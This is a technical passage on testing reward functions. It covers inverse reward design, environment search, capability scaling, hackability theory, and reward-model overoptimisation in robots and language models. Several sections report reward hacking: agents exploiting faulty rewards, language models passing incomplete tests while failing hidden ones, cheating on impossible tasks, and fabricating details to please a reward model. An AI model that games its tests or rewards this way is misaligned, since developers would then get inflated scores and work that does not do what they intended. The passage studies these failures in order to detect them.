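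$$d=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ x-\text{limit})}{\text{severe level}-\text{limit}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the highest value in the run. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a peak of 201 scores 0.005 and a peak of 500 scores 1. They also drop rules that conflict with the task, since a robot can't put a bottle in a wine rack without tilting it.

Measures of how a policy does a task don't replace the success rate. *RoboEval* (2025) found that measures of fluency, precision and coordination reveal differences that success rates don't show, but the success rate still separated policies best.

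Some requirements are hard to write as limits, so the evaluator needs raters to judge them. Asking raters whether the robot's motion looks "natural" is vague. A designer may be happy for a warehouse robot to move in a way no person would, as long as it's quiet and doesn't drop things, so specific questions about noise or rough handling are usually a better test of the designer's intent.

Raters also need information that the video doesn't show. The evaluator can plot contact force under a clip of scratching, or speed and direction of travel under a clip of walking. The same applies when a vision-language model is the judge. In the *Bird's-Eye View* study, the model scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when people looked at the clips. They then recorded those clips again.

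Finally, the evaluator should have at least two people, preferably people who didn't write the reward, rate a shared set of clips. Some clips should be repeated without warning the raters. The report should give agreement separately for completion and manner, with the number of clips behind each figure. It should also give the rate of exact matches or the average gap between scores alongside correlations, because two raters can rank clips identically while one is consistently harsher. In the *Bird's-Eye View* study, the raters' completion scores correlated at 0.83 but matched exactly on only 42% of the shared clips, so with a pass mark of four out of five, a policy could have passed with one rater and failed with the other.

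## Changing the environment and strengthening the optimiser

Even careful raters can judge only the behaviour they see, which comes from an agent with a fixed amount of training in a fixed set of situations. A fault in the reward function stays hidden if nothing in those situations triggers it, or if the agent isn't skilled enough to exploit it. An evaluator can look for such faults by changing the environment and training stronger agents on the same reward.

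### What a written reward leaves open

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, and tests her reward on maps that contain nothing else. Later the robot encounters lava. Her reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it.

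Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. She chose it because it produced good behaviour on her training maps, so it carries information about her preferences there. The probability that she writes a reward with weights $\tilde w$, if her true weights are $w^*$, is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

$\tilde M$ is the training environment. The vector $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature counts of a robot that follows the written reward, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. $\beta$ expresses how reliably Alice picks rewards that lead to good behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

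$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

$\tilde Z$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Without it, a true reward that gave high values to every behaviour would look likely whatever she wrote.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and a shortcut over four squares of grass. Alice writes −1 per dirt square and −2 per grass square, and lava gets 0 by default. The robot takes the dirt route, for a return of −6 instead of −8. Her true value for grass might be −1 or −2, and for lava 0 or −20, with all four combinations equally likely beforehand. If half of the rewards she could have written lead to each route, and $\beta$ is 1, the probabilities become:

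| True value of grass | True value of lava | True return, dirt route | True return, grass route | Probability after seeing Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 6% |
| −1 | −20 | −6 | −4 | 6% |
| −2 | 0 | −6 | −8 | 44% |
| −2 | −20 | −6 | −8 | 44% |

Alice's reward is good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava, because neither training route crosses lava. Suppose that on a new map the direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses six squares of dirt. If lava is worth 0, the direct route is better, with a return of −3 against −6. If lava is worth −20, the direct route has a return of −23, so the detour is better. Rewards that fit Alice's choice equally well therefore favour different routes on this map, which makes it a good map to show her.

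Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot resolve such disagreements itself by planning for the worst case among the plausible rewards, which in this example means taking the detour. On test maps with 5% lava, these robots entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

Another test used two sensors that both identified the terrain correctly on the training maps. On the test maps, one mistook lava for grass and the other mistook it for the target. Alice's reward could not show which sensor she would have trusted, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

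This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will work better. Their model also treats a designer's errors as independent noise, whereas most of the designers in the Hungry Thirsty study made the same kind of mistake. The method can't recover the true reward unless the candidate reward functions include something close to it.

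### Searching for revealing environments

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, turn this inference into a search:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the environments seen so far.
2. A program infers which true rewards could explain it.
3. The program samples new environments and estimates how much the designer's response to each would narrow the possibilities.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward.

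The score for a candidate environment $M$ is the expected drop in uncertainty about the true weights $w$:

$$f(M)=H[w\mid D]-\mathbb{E}\big[H[w\mid D,\tilde w_M]\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $D$ is the record of environments and rewards so far, and $\tilde w_M$ is the reward the designer would write after seeing $M$. In Alice's case, another map of dirt and grass could remove at most about 0.53 bits, the remaining uncertainty about grass. A map with a lava crossing could remove up to 1 bit by showing whether she minds lava. The search would therefore favour the lava map, even without a rule that lava is dangerous.

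He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. There were about 274,000 possible arrangements, too many to check by hand. With simulated designers, the search led to better rewards than choosing arrangements at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful arrangements looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road.

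They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds, with each of the three ways of choosing arrangements. There was no true reward to compare with, so they checked the resulting behaviour against seven rules:

| Rule | Violation |
|---|---|
| Maximum speed | The car exceeds the limit |
| Minimum speed | The car drives too slowly or backs up |
| Comfort | It steers or accelerates too hard |
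| Other cars | It hits one |
| Obstacles | It hits one |
| Road edge | It leaves the road |
| Lane | It enters the wrong lane while merging |

Rewards designed with the information search led to the fewest rule violations on average in new arrangements. The rules made a fair test because the rewards did not include them. He and Dragan left them out partly because breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a driver brakes hard on seeing an accident ahead.

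The violation total adds one for each rule broken at each time step, so a car that spends three steps in the wrong lane scores worse than one that hits another car for one step. An evaluator should report each rule separately.

The rules also missed some of the failures the experts disliked most. In several of the arrangements they rated worst, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules. Tailgating doesn't break any of them either. A search that looked only for rule violations would have skipped these cases, so the evaluator also needs someone to watch the behaviour. The search also can't find a problem that its simulator never generates. For example, it can't reveal Alice's preferences about lava if no map contains any.

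### Stronger agents and sudden drops

A reward can also pass in every environment because the agent isn't yet good enough to find its loopholes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiment on this. They used simulations of highway traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each they chose a true reward, and across the four they wrote nine faulty ones, of three kinds:

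| Kind of fault | Meaning | Example from traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right terms with the wrong weights | Lane changes cost too little |
| Ontological | A different measure of the same idea | Average speed replaces commute time |
| Scope | The right measure over too small an area | The reward counts speed only near the merge |

They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them with the true ones. They made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In some environments they also trained for longer, allowed more precise actions or supplied better observations.

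With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and coincided with a change in the agents' behaviour. For example, small networks controlling a car on a ramp learned to merge into the highway traffic, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. If merging slows all ten cars to 25 metres per second, but parking one lets the other nine drive at 30, then parking raises the average speed to 27, even though the parked car never reaches its destination.

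The true reward can fall without the given reward rising. When Pan and colleagues let the cars control their acceleration more finely, the true reward dropped while the given reward stayed about the same, so an engineer watching only the training score would have missed the drop.

Testing only one kind of capability can also miss a fault. One Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward did not drop as the networks grew, but with longer training it rose and then fell.

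A high correlation between the two rewards does not guarantee safety either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs per agent and found it was positive in most cases, including some where stronger agents did badly. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents at the start of training, so an evaluator who tests only the latter will tend to overestimate how well the rewards agree.

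They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they report did poorly on at least one task, where it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether the agents in the insulin experiment succeeded depends on which reward is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues trained agents to reduce the patient's health risk and took the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same task with cost as the faulty reward and health as the true one. By that standard, the larger networks would have done well. Stronger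 optimisation reveals that two objectives diverge, but only the designer can decide which one matters.

### The same test with language models

Recent experiments have found the same pattern in language models, though not in every case. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward, and scored the programs on a complete set not used in training. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, a decline that would have been missed if training had stopped at the peak.

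Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of small grid tasks in which the agent sees one reward and a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it. They attribute this to the models' early competence, which let the models settle on behaviour that earned high reward before they found a safer alternative.

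A high hidden score can also mislead. In one task, the hidden score measured whether the agent accepted being interrupted, and one model scored near the maximum because it misidentified the interruption square as an item to collect and walked into it. A different symbol on that square might have produced different behaviour, which is a reason to combine both kinds of test.

Other results seem to contradict Pan and colleagues. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, but not the tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores. More search did not reliably close this gap. The worst gaps grew with program size, by about 27 percentage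 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by contrast, more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Its tasks can be passed only by cheating, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set.

The difference probably lies in whether an agent can score highly and also do what the designer intended. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes both the visible and the hidden tests, so greater skill improves both scores. The gap between those scores also includes failures by agents that tried to combine the features and couldn't. On Pan's highway and in the impossible tasks, the highest score requires doing something the designer doesn't want, and skill makes that easier. So before training larger agents, an evaluator should check whether the best behaviour the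 designer can imagine would also earn the highest reward.

### Why an imperfect reward always has a weak point

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a reward could be safe against any amount of optimisation. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy is an improvement under one and a deterioration under the other. Formally, there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

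$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_i$ is the expected return under reward $i$. A reward is trivial if it gives all policies the same expected return. Their theorem states that, over the set of all policies, two non-trivial rewards that are not hackable must order the policies identically.

The delivery robot shows why a simplified reward can fail even when it looks harmless. The true reward gives 10, 6 and 1 for rooms A, B and C. A simpler reward gives 10, 1 and 1, ignoring the difference between B and C. If the robot always enters the same room, the two rewards never rank two choices in opposite orders. But a robot that enters A 20% of the time and C otherwise has an expected reward of 2.8 under both. This is better than always entering B under the simpler reward, where B earns 1, but worse under the true reward, where B earns 6.

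The argument is easiest for agents that may toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one policy for the whole run:

1. If two non-trivial rewards never contradict each other, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
2. Any policy $\pi$ has the same value under the first reward as a mixture that follows the best policy with probability $\alpha$ and the worst one otherwise. Under the second reward, the matching probability is $\beta$.
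3. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, a mixture with a probability halfway between them beats $\pi$ under one reward and loses to it under the other.
4. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every policy, and the two orderings are the same.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose each action separately. It also holds if one considers only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

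This means that any non-trivial reward with even one error in its ordering of policies is hackable, and leaving out a minor detail is enough to cause such an error. The label "hackable" is therefore of little use for choosing between rewards, because it applies to both nearly perfect and terrible ones.

The conclusion weakens if the agent has only a limited set of policies. For any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that some imperfect but non-trivial reward never contradicts the true one. Suppose a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1. A reward that ignores only the kitchen never ranks a worse result above a better one, but a reward that counts only the attic does, because it prefers a clean attic alone to a clean bedroom and kitchen. Most learning algorithms, however, try actions at random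 while they train, so they search a much larger set.

Limited optimisation also weakens it. The theorem proves that a bad change exists, but training may not make that change. In the example with the simpler reward, training leads the robot to room A, which is best under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability doesn't show whether an agent's final policy is good.

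*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains why some reward errors do little harm under policy gradient methods, which gradually make well-rewarded outputs more likely. An error hardly matters if it concerns outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. Some errors even help, by steering the agent away from mediocre outputs on which it would otherwise get stuck. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a theoretical model, that an imperfect reward can be useful when an agent of limited ability optimises it but disastrous when a sufficiently capable one does. Whether a reward is safe therefore depends on how hard the agent will optimise it, and an experiment has to measure this dependence.

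### Running the tests

To test new environments, an evaluator can work through these steps:

1. List what stayed the same in training, such as missing terrain, sensors that always agreed, doors that were always open and typical distances.
2. Change each of these separately. Lock the door to the best room, make two sensors disagree, or move the food further from the water, which was enough to expose many of the Hungry Thirsty rewards.
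3. If a simulator can generate many environments, search for those where plausible true rewards disagree.
4. Train a new policy in each changed environment and judge what it does.

Retraining the policy in the changed environment matters because the old policy may fail there even if the reward is right. Gleave and colleagues tested the reward itself by retraining in a maze with a moved wall.

To test stronger optimisation, the evaluator trains agents of several sizes, with several random seeds, and saves copies throughout training. At least one agent should be more capable than the one the designer plans to use. Finer actions and better sensors are worth trying if the finished system might get them. The evaluator then plots the given reward and an independent measure against training time, and again against model size. The independent measure, such as hidden tests, human ratings or a count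 of violations, plays no part in training or in choosing between agents.

| Given reward | Independent measure | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training has not reached a serious fault |
| Rises | Falls | The reward favours behaviour that is worse by the independent measure |
| Flat | Falls | The agent is giving up something the reward doesn't count |
| Rises | Flat | The agent is gaining reward for something irrelevant, or the measure has reached its limit |
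| Falls | Falls | Training is probably failing, which is no evidence against the reward |

The direction of the curves is more informative than the distance between them, since the two measures often have different units and the gap can be large even for a weak agent that isn't exploiting anything. If the curves diverge, the evaluator should take one agent from before the split and one from after, and run both many times. Suppose the later agent has the higher return under the given reward. If people prefer the earlier agent, this suggests that the later one has a lower return under the true reward, which would make the two rewards hackable in the sense of the theorem. Videos of the two agents will usually show what the given reward gets wrong. If people prefer the later agent, the independent measure is at fault.

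Averages can hide the start of reward hacking, so it helps to also plot the share of runs that exploit the reward. *SimHack* (2026) defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled runs do so. That threshold is far too late to intervene in a safety-critical system, but it gives a consistent way to compare rewards.

Stopping training early can give false reassurance. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two language models tried to cheat on programming tasks in the first 10 or so training steps and failed. They went back to solving the problems properly, then began to cheat successfully after about step 25. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds in both models.

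If the curves never diverge, the result holds only for the range the evaluator tested. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that exploitation of faulty programming tests did not measurably grow, but limits that finding to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 training steps and short tasks.

A repaired reward needs the same test as the original. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill repaired several of Pan's faulty rewards using simulated preferences between runs, then trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance under the true reward held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

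## When the reward is a learned model

Preferences can replace a written reward as well as repair one. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good story, so engineers collect people's comparisons and train a neural network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then supplies the reward. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so a response's reward is also its return.

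### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The standard Bradley-Terry model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, turns the two rewards into a probability that the person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward model. If the responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the model predicts that people choose the first about 73% of the time. If the person chose the first, the loss for this pair is $\log(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.31. If the person chose the second, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs. Soft-TAC was designed to replace this cross-entropy loss.

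The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the prediction nor which response is best.

Developers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. This is another form of the ranking comparison in the driving and Lunar Lander examples. If there are no ties, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.6.

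*RewardBench 2* is a harder version of this test. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of them, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would get 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the model scores every right answer above every wrong one without scoring some right answers much higher than others. The best model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

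### How an accurate model can train bad behaviour

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer. Sound answers have a true reward of 1, vague ones 0.5, and answers with convincing but fabricated details 0. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives fabricated answers 2. Before training, 49.5% of answers are sound, 49.5% are vague and 1% are fabricated.

This reward model is 96% accurate on random pairs of different kinds of answer, but the policy that maximises it fabricates every answer and has the lowest possible true reward. If only 0.1% of the test answers were fabricated, the model's accuracy would rise to 99.6%, but the policy that maximises it would be just as bad.

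Fluri and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: a reward model can fit its training data closely and still produce a policy with high regret. The reason is that an error measured on a dataset weights each mistake by how common the response is in that dataset, while regret depends on how common it is after training. The argument behind EPIC's regret bound applies here too. If $\varepsilon$ is the average absolute error on the data, and neither the truly best policy nor the trained one produces any response more than $K$ times as often as it occurs there, then

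$$\text{regret}\le 2K\varepsilon$$

In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $K$ is 100, which gives a bound of 4. With fabrication at 0.1%, the test error falls by a factor of ten to 0.002, but $K$ rises to 1,000, so the bound is still 4.

One remedy is to distrust the reward model where it has little data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a policy trained on the fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds, provided the data cover the right responses. This resembles the cautious robot that planned for the worst plausible value of lava.

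The more common remedy is to limit how far training moves the policy. Developers measure the movement by the KL divergence, which is 0 if the trained model gives every response the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change. With a penalty on this divergence, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller penalty means a larger $\beta$ and stronger optimisation. Applied to the three kinds of answer, this gives:

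| Strength $\beta$ | Fabricated answers | Average reward from the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 73% | 1.72 | 0.26 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague answers with sound ones. Later it mostly adds fabricated answers, and the true reward falls while the learned model's score keeps rising.

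### Over-optimisation since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall systematically. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from them. The researchers then optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

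$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now fitted constants. Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Its curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random noise in the reward model probably can't explain the fall. If the errors were independent of the true reward, and both had normal distributions with equal variance, the true reward would rise on average by half as much as the score. A decline requires errors that are unusually large among the highest-scoring responses, such as the fabricated answers.

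Later work has changed parts of this picture. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues derive one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence (not the $K$ above), the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

This implies that a developer should let the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. The gains from more data are also slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score for the smallest reward model, but $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

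The curve doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so picking the best response from a larger sample does no harm. It also cites an analysis in which the true reward can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a rising curve will soon turn or that a falling one will keep falling.

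Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies did not over-optimise more. By contrast, in a study of story writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that with one kind of reward model, a policy with 8 billion parameters reached its best gold rating around training step 130, compared with around step 320 for one with 4 billion. Larger policies may have learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

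### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained model?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench produced worse language models.

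Malik and colleagues got a much better result for one use of reward models, choosing the best of several responses. They had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

The result was different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The average was 54.1 before training. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised it to about 60, so the benchmark could be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank decent ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they started from a different language model than the model being trained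 did. They advise copying the recipe of a successful reward model rather than the model itself.

In best-of-16, the reward model scores only responses that the original language model wrote. In training, its scores also determine which responses the language model writes next, and it then has to score those. Most of the tests also measured skills such as mathematics and coding, so even the correlation of 0.87 is weak evidence about preferences over manner.

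A reward model can also be accurate and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards of a policy's likely responses are spread. Suppose a policy produces a good and a bad response equally often. Rewards of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 have a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the responses correctly, but the second gives training almost nothing to work with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

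$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

In the example, this factor is about 14 times larger for the second pair of rewards. Rescaling would fix the problem in the example, but it would not fix a reward model whose large differences all involve responses that the policy almost never writes.

To test the theory, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons involving the policy's own responses and comparisons from an existing dataset. They also made a second version of the reward that served as the true one, squeezing its values together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five models and both versions of the true reward.

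| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models did. Early in training, one learned model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass through the prompts, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, including one the researchers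 built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. With longer training, the learned models stopped raising the true reward sooner, and some began to lower it.

Variance therefore mostly affects how fast the policy improves, and an evaluator should assess it separately from intent. A squeezed reward still encodes the right preferences. Rejecting it because the policy had barely improved would be the rollout method's first error, blaming a good reward for a failure of training.

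*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tried to make accuracy a better predictor of improvement by ignoring mistakes that probably don't matter. The revised measure doesn't penalise a reward model for ranking a bad response above a good one if the bad one's reward is below the policy's current average, because training is then unlikely to make the bad response more common. The researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The revised measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

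In Raychev and colleagues' study of story writing, the more accurate judges usually trained worse policies. The judges were reward models that compared two stories and picked the better one, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. The gold judge was a larger model trained on Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned agreed with it more often at every size tested, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained by the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. An earlier version of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

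The gold judge may have been biased, though, since it too answered without reasoning and came from the same model family. A different judge preferred the supposedly better stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line. A person who read twenty of them would surely have noticed, but the gold judge compared only two stories at a time.

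Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with comparable scores on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily during training with both, but one policy collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

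A developer can look for such tendencies before training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) gives a procedure for replacing one reward model with another:

1. Sample about 16 responses from the current policy for each of a few hundred prompts.
2. Score them with both reward models on a common scale, and record the change in reward, $\Delta r$.
3. Measure a behaviour $f$ in each response, such as its length.
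4. Compute the covariance of $f$ and $\Delta r$ among responses to the same prompt, and average it over prompts.

If longer responses tend to gain reward under the new model, the covariance is positive and training should make responses longer. The developer can do the same with quality scores from a stronger judge. The forecast becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, so the developer repeats the measurement during training. The procedure also detects only the behaviours that someone thought to measure.

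### Robot reward models and how a task is done

Reward models for robots usually take a video as input and estimate how well the robot is doing the task. Researchers often grade them by Value-Order Correlation, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the order of the frames in a video of an expert. A good model's scores should rise as the expert gets closer to finishing, but a program that only counted frames would also get a perfect score.

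*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a paper on why robot reward models need data on bad behaviour, describes a robot instructed to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The robot put the lid on the table but hit the bowl on the way. Three recent reward models still gave the run high scores because the lid kept getting closer to the table.

Tian and colleagues therefore compared the models' rewards with human scores of robot runs from RoboArena. In that project, evaluators in different places give real robots a task, watch several policies attempt it, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. For each reward model, Tian and colleagues added up the rewards over each run and checked how often the run that the evaluator scored higher also had the higher total. All three models agreed with the evaluators fairly well on simple tasks and much less on difficult ones.

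| Task | Pairs ranked as the evaluator did | Pairs ranked the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 72% to 77% | 23% to 28% |
| Using a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard | 52% to 62% | 38% to 48% |

Guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from adding up the rewards, since a slow run has more steps to add. But the same models gave rising rewards while a robot spilled nuts beside a plate, and the length of the run can't explain that.

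Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Researchers use robot datasets to teach robots by imitation and discard the failures, so the datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. One of the three models learned from artificial failures, made by altering videos of successes, for example by shuffling their frames. These altered videos don't look much like real failures, such as a robot losing its grip.

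To test this explanation, the researchers gave one model, which uses GPT-5, examples of failure before it judged new runs. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding video of real failures raised agreement by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, agreement rose by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a reward for every moment of the failed run. The model produced those rewards itself. The researchers had it score each pair of runs ten times and kept the scores that ranked the pair as the evaluator had.

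This supports the case for collecting examples of bad behaviour, but the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller. Tian and colleagues also discuss several objections, including that the models receive no force or sound signals. They reply that people judge these runs well without them. To the objection that a model could report when it is uncertain, they respond that nobody can calibrate a model's false approvals using only successes. Deliberately causing dangerous failures would be hard to justify, so they mainly ask laboratories to keep the failures they already have.

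The study did not train any robots on the three reward models. It measured their accuracy on a fixed set of runs, which has the same limits as it does for language models. This measure improves on Value-Order Correlation because it includes bad runs and checks the models against a person's judgement.

### When passing the tests is the reward

For programming, developers can skip the reward model and run automated tests, giving a reward of 1 to a program that passes and 0 to one that fails. This avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* notes that unit tests are inherently incomplete. Here the success metric is also the training reward, so a high pass rate isn't evidence that the reward is right. In the experiments where models learned to pass incomplete tests while failing complete ones, researchers could detect the problem only because the complete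 tests were kept out of training.

More hidden tests can reveal wrong output, but they do little to measure whether another programmer could understand or maintain the code. To measure that, an evaluator can give experienced reviewers a mix of passing and failing programs, without the test results, and ask which they would accept. If 60 of 100 programs pass and the reviewers accept 36 of those, 40% of the rewarded programs are unacceptable to them. If that share grows during training, rewarding the model for passing the tests is moving it away from what reviewers want. Programs that fail the tests but satisfy the reviewers are also worth checking, since the tests may require a detail missing from the task description.

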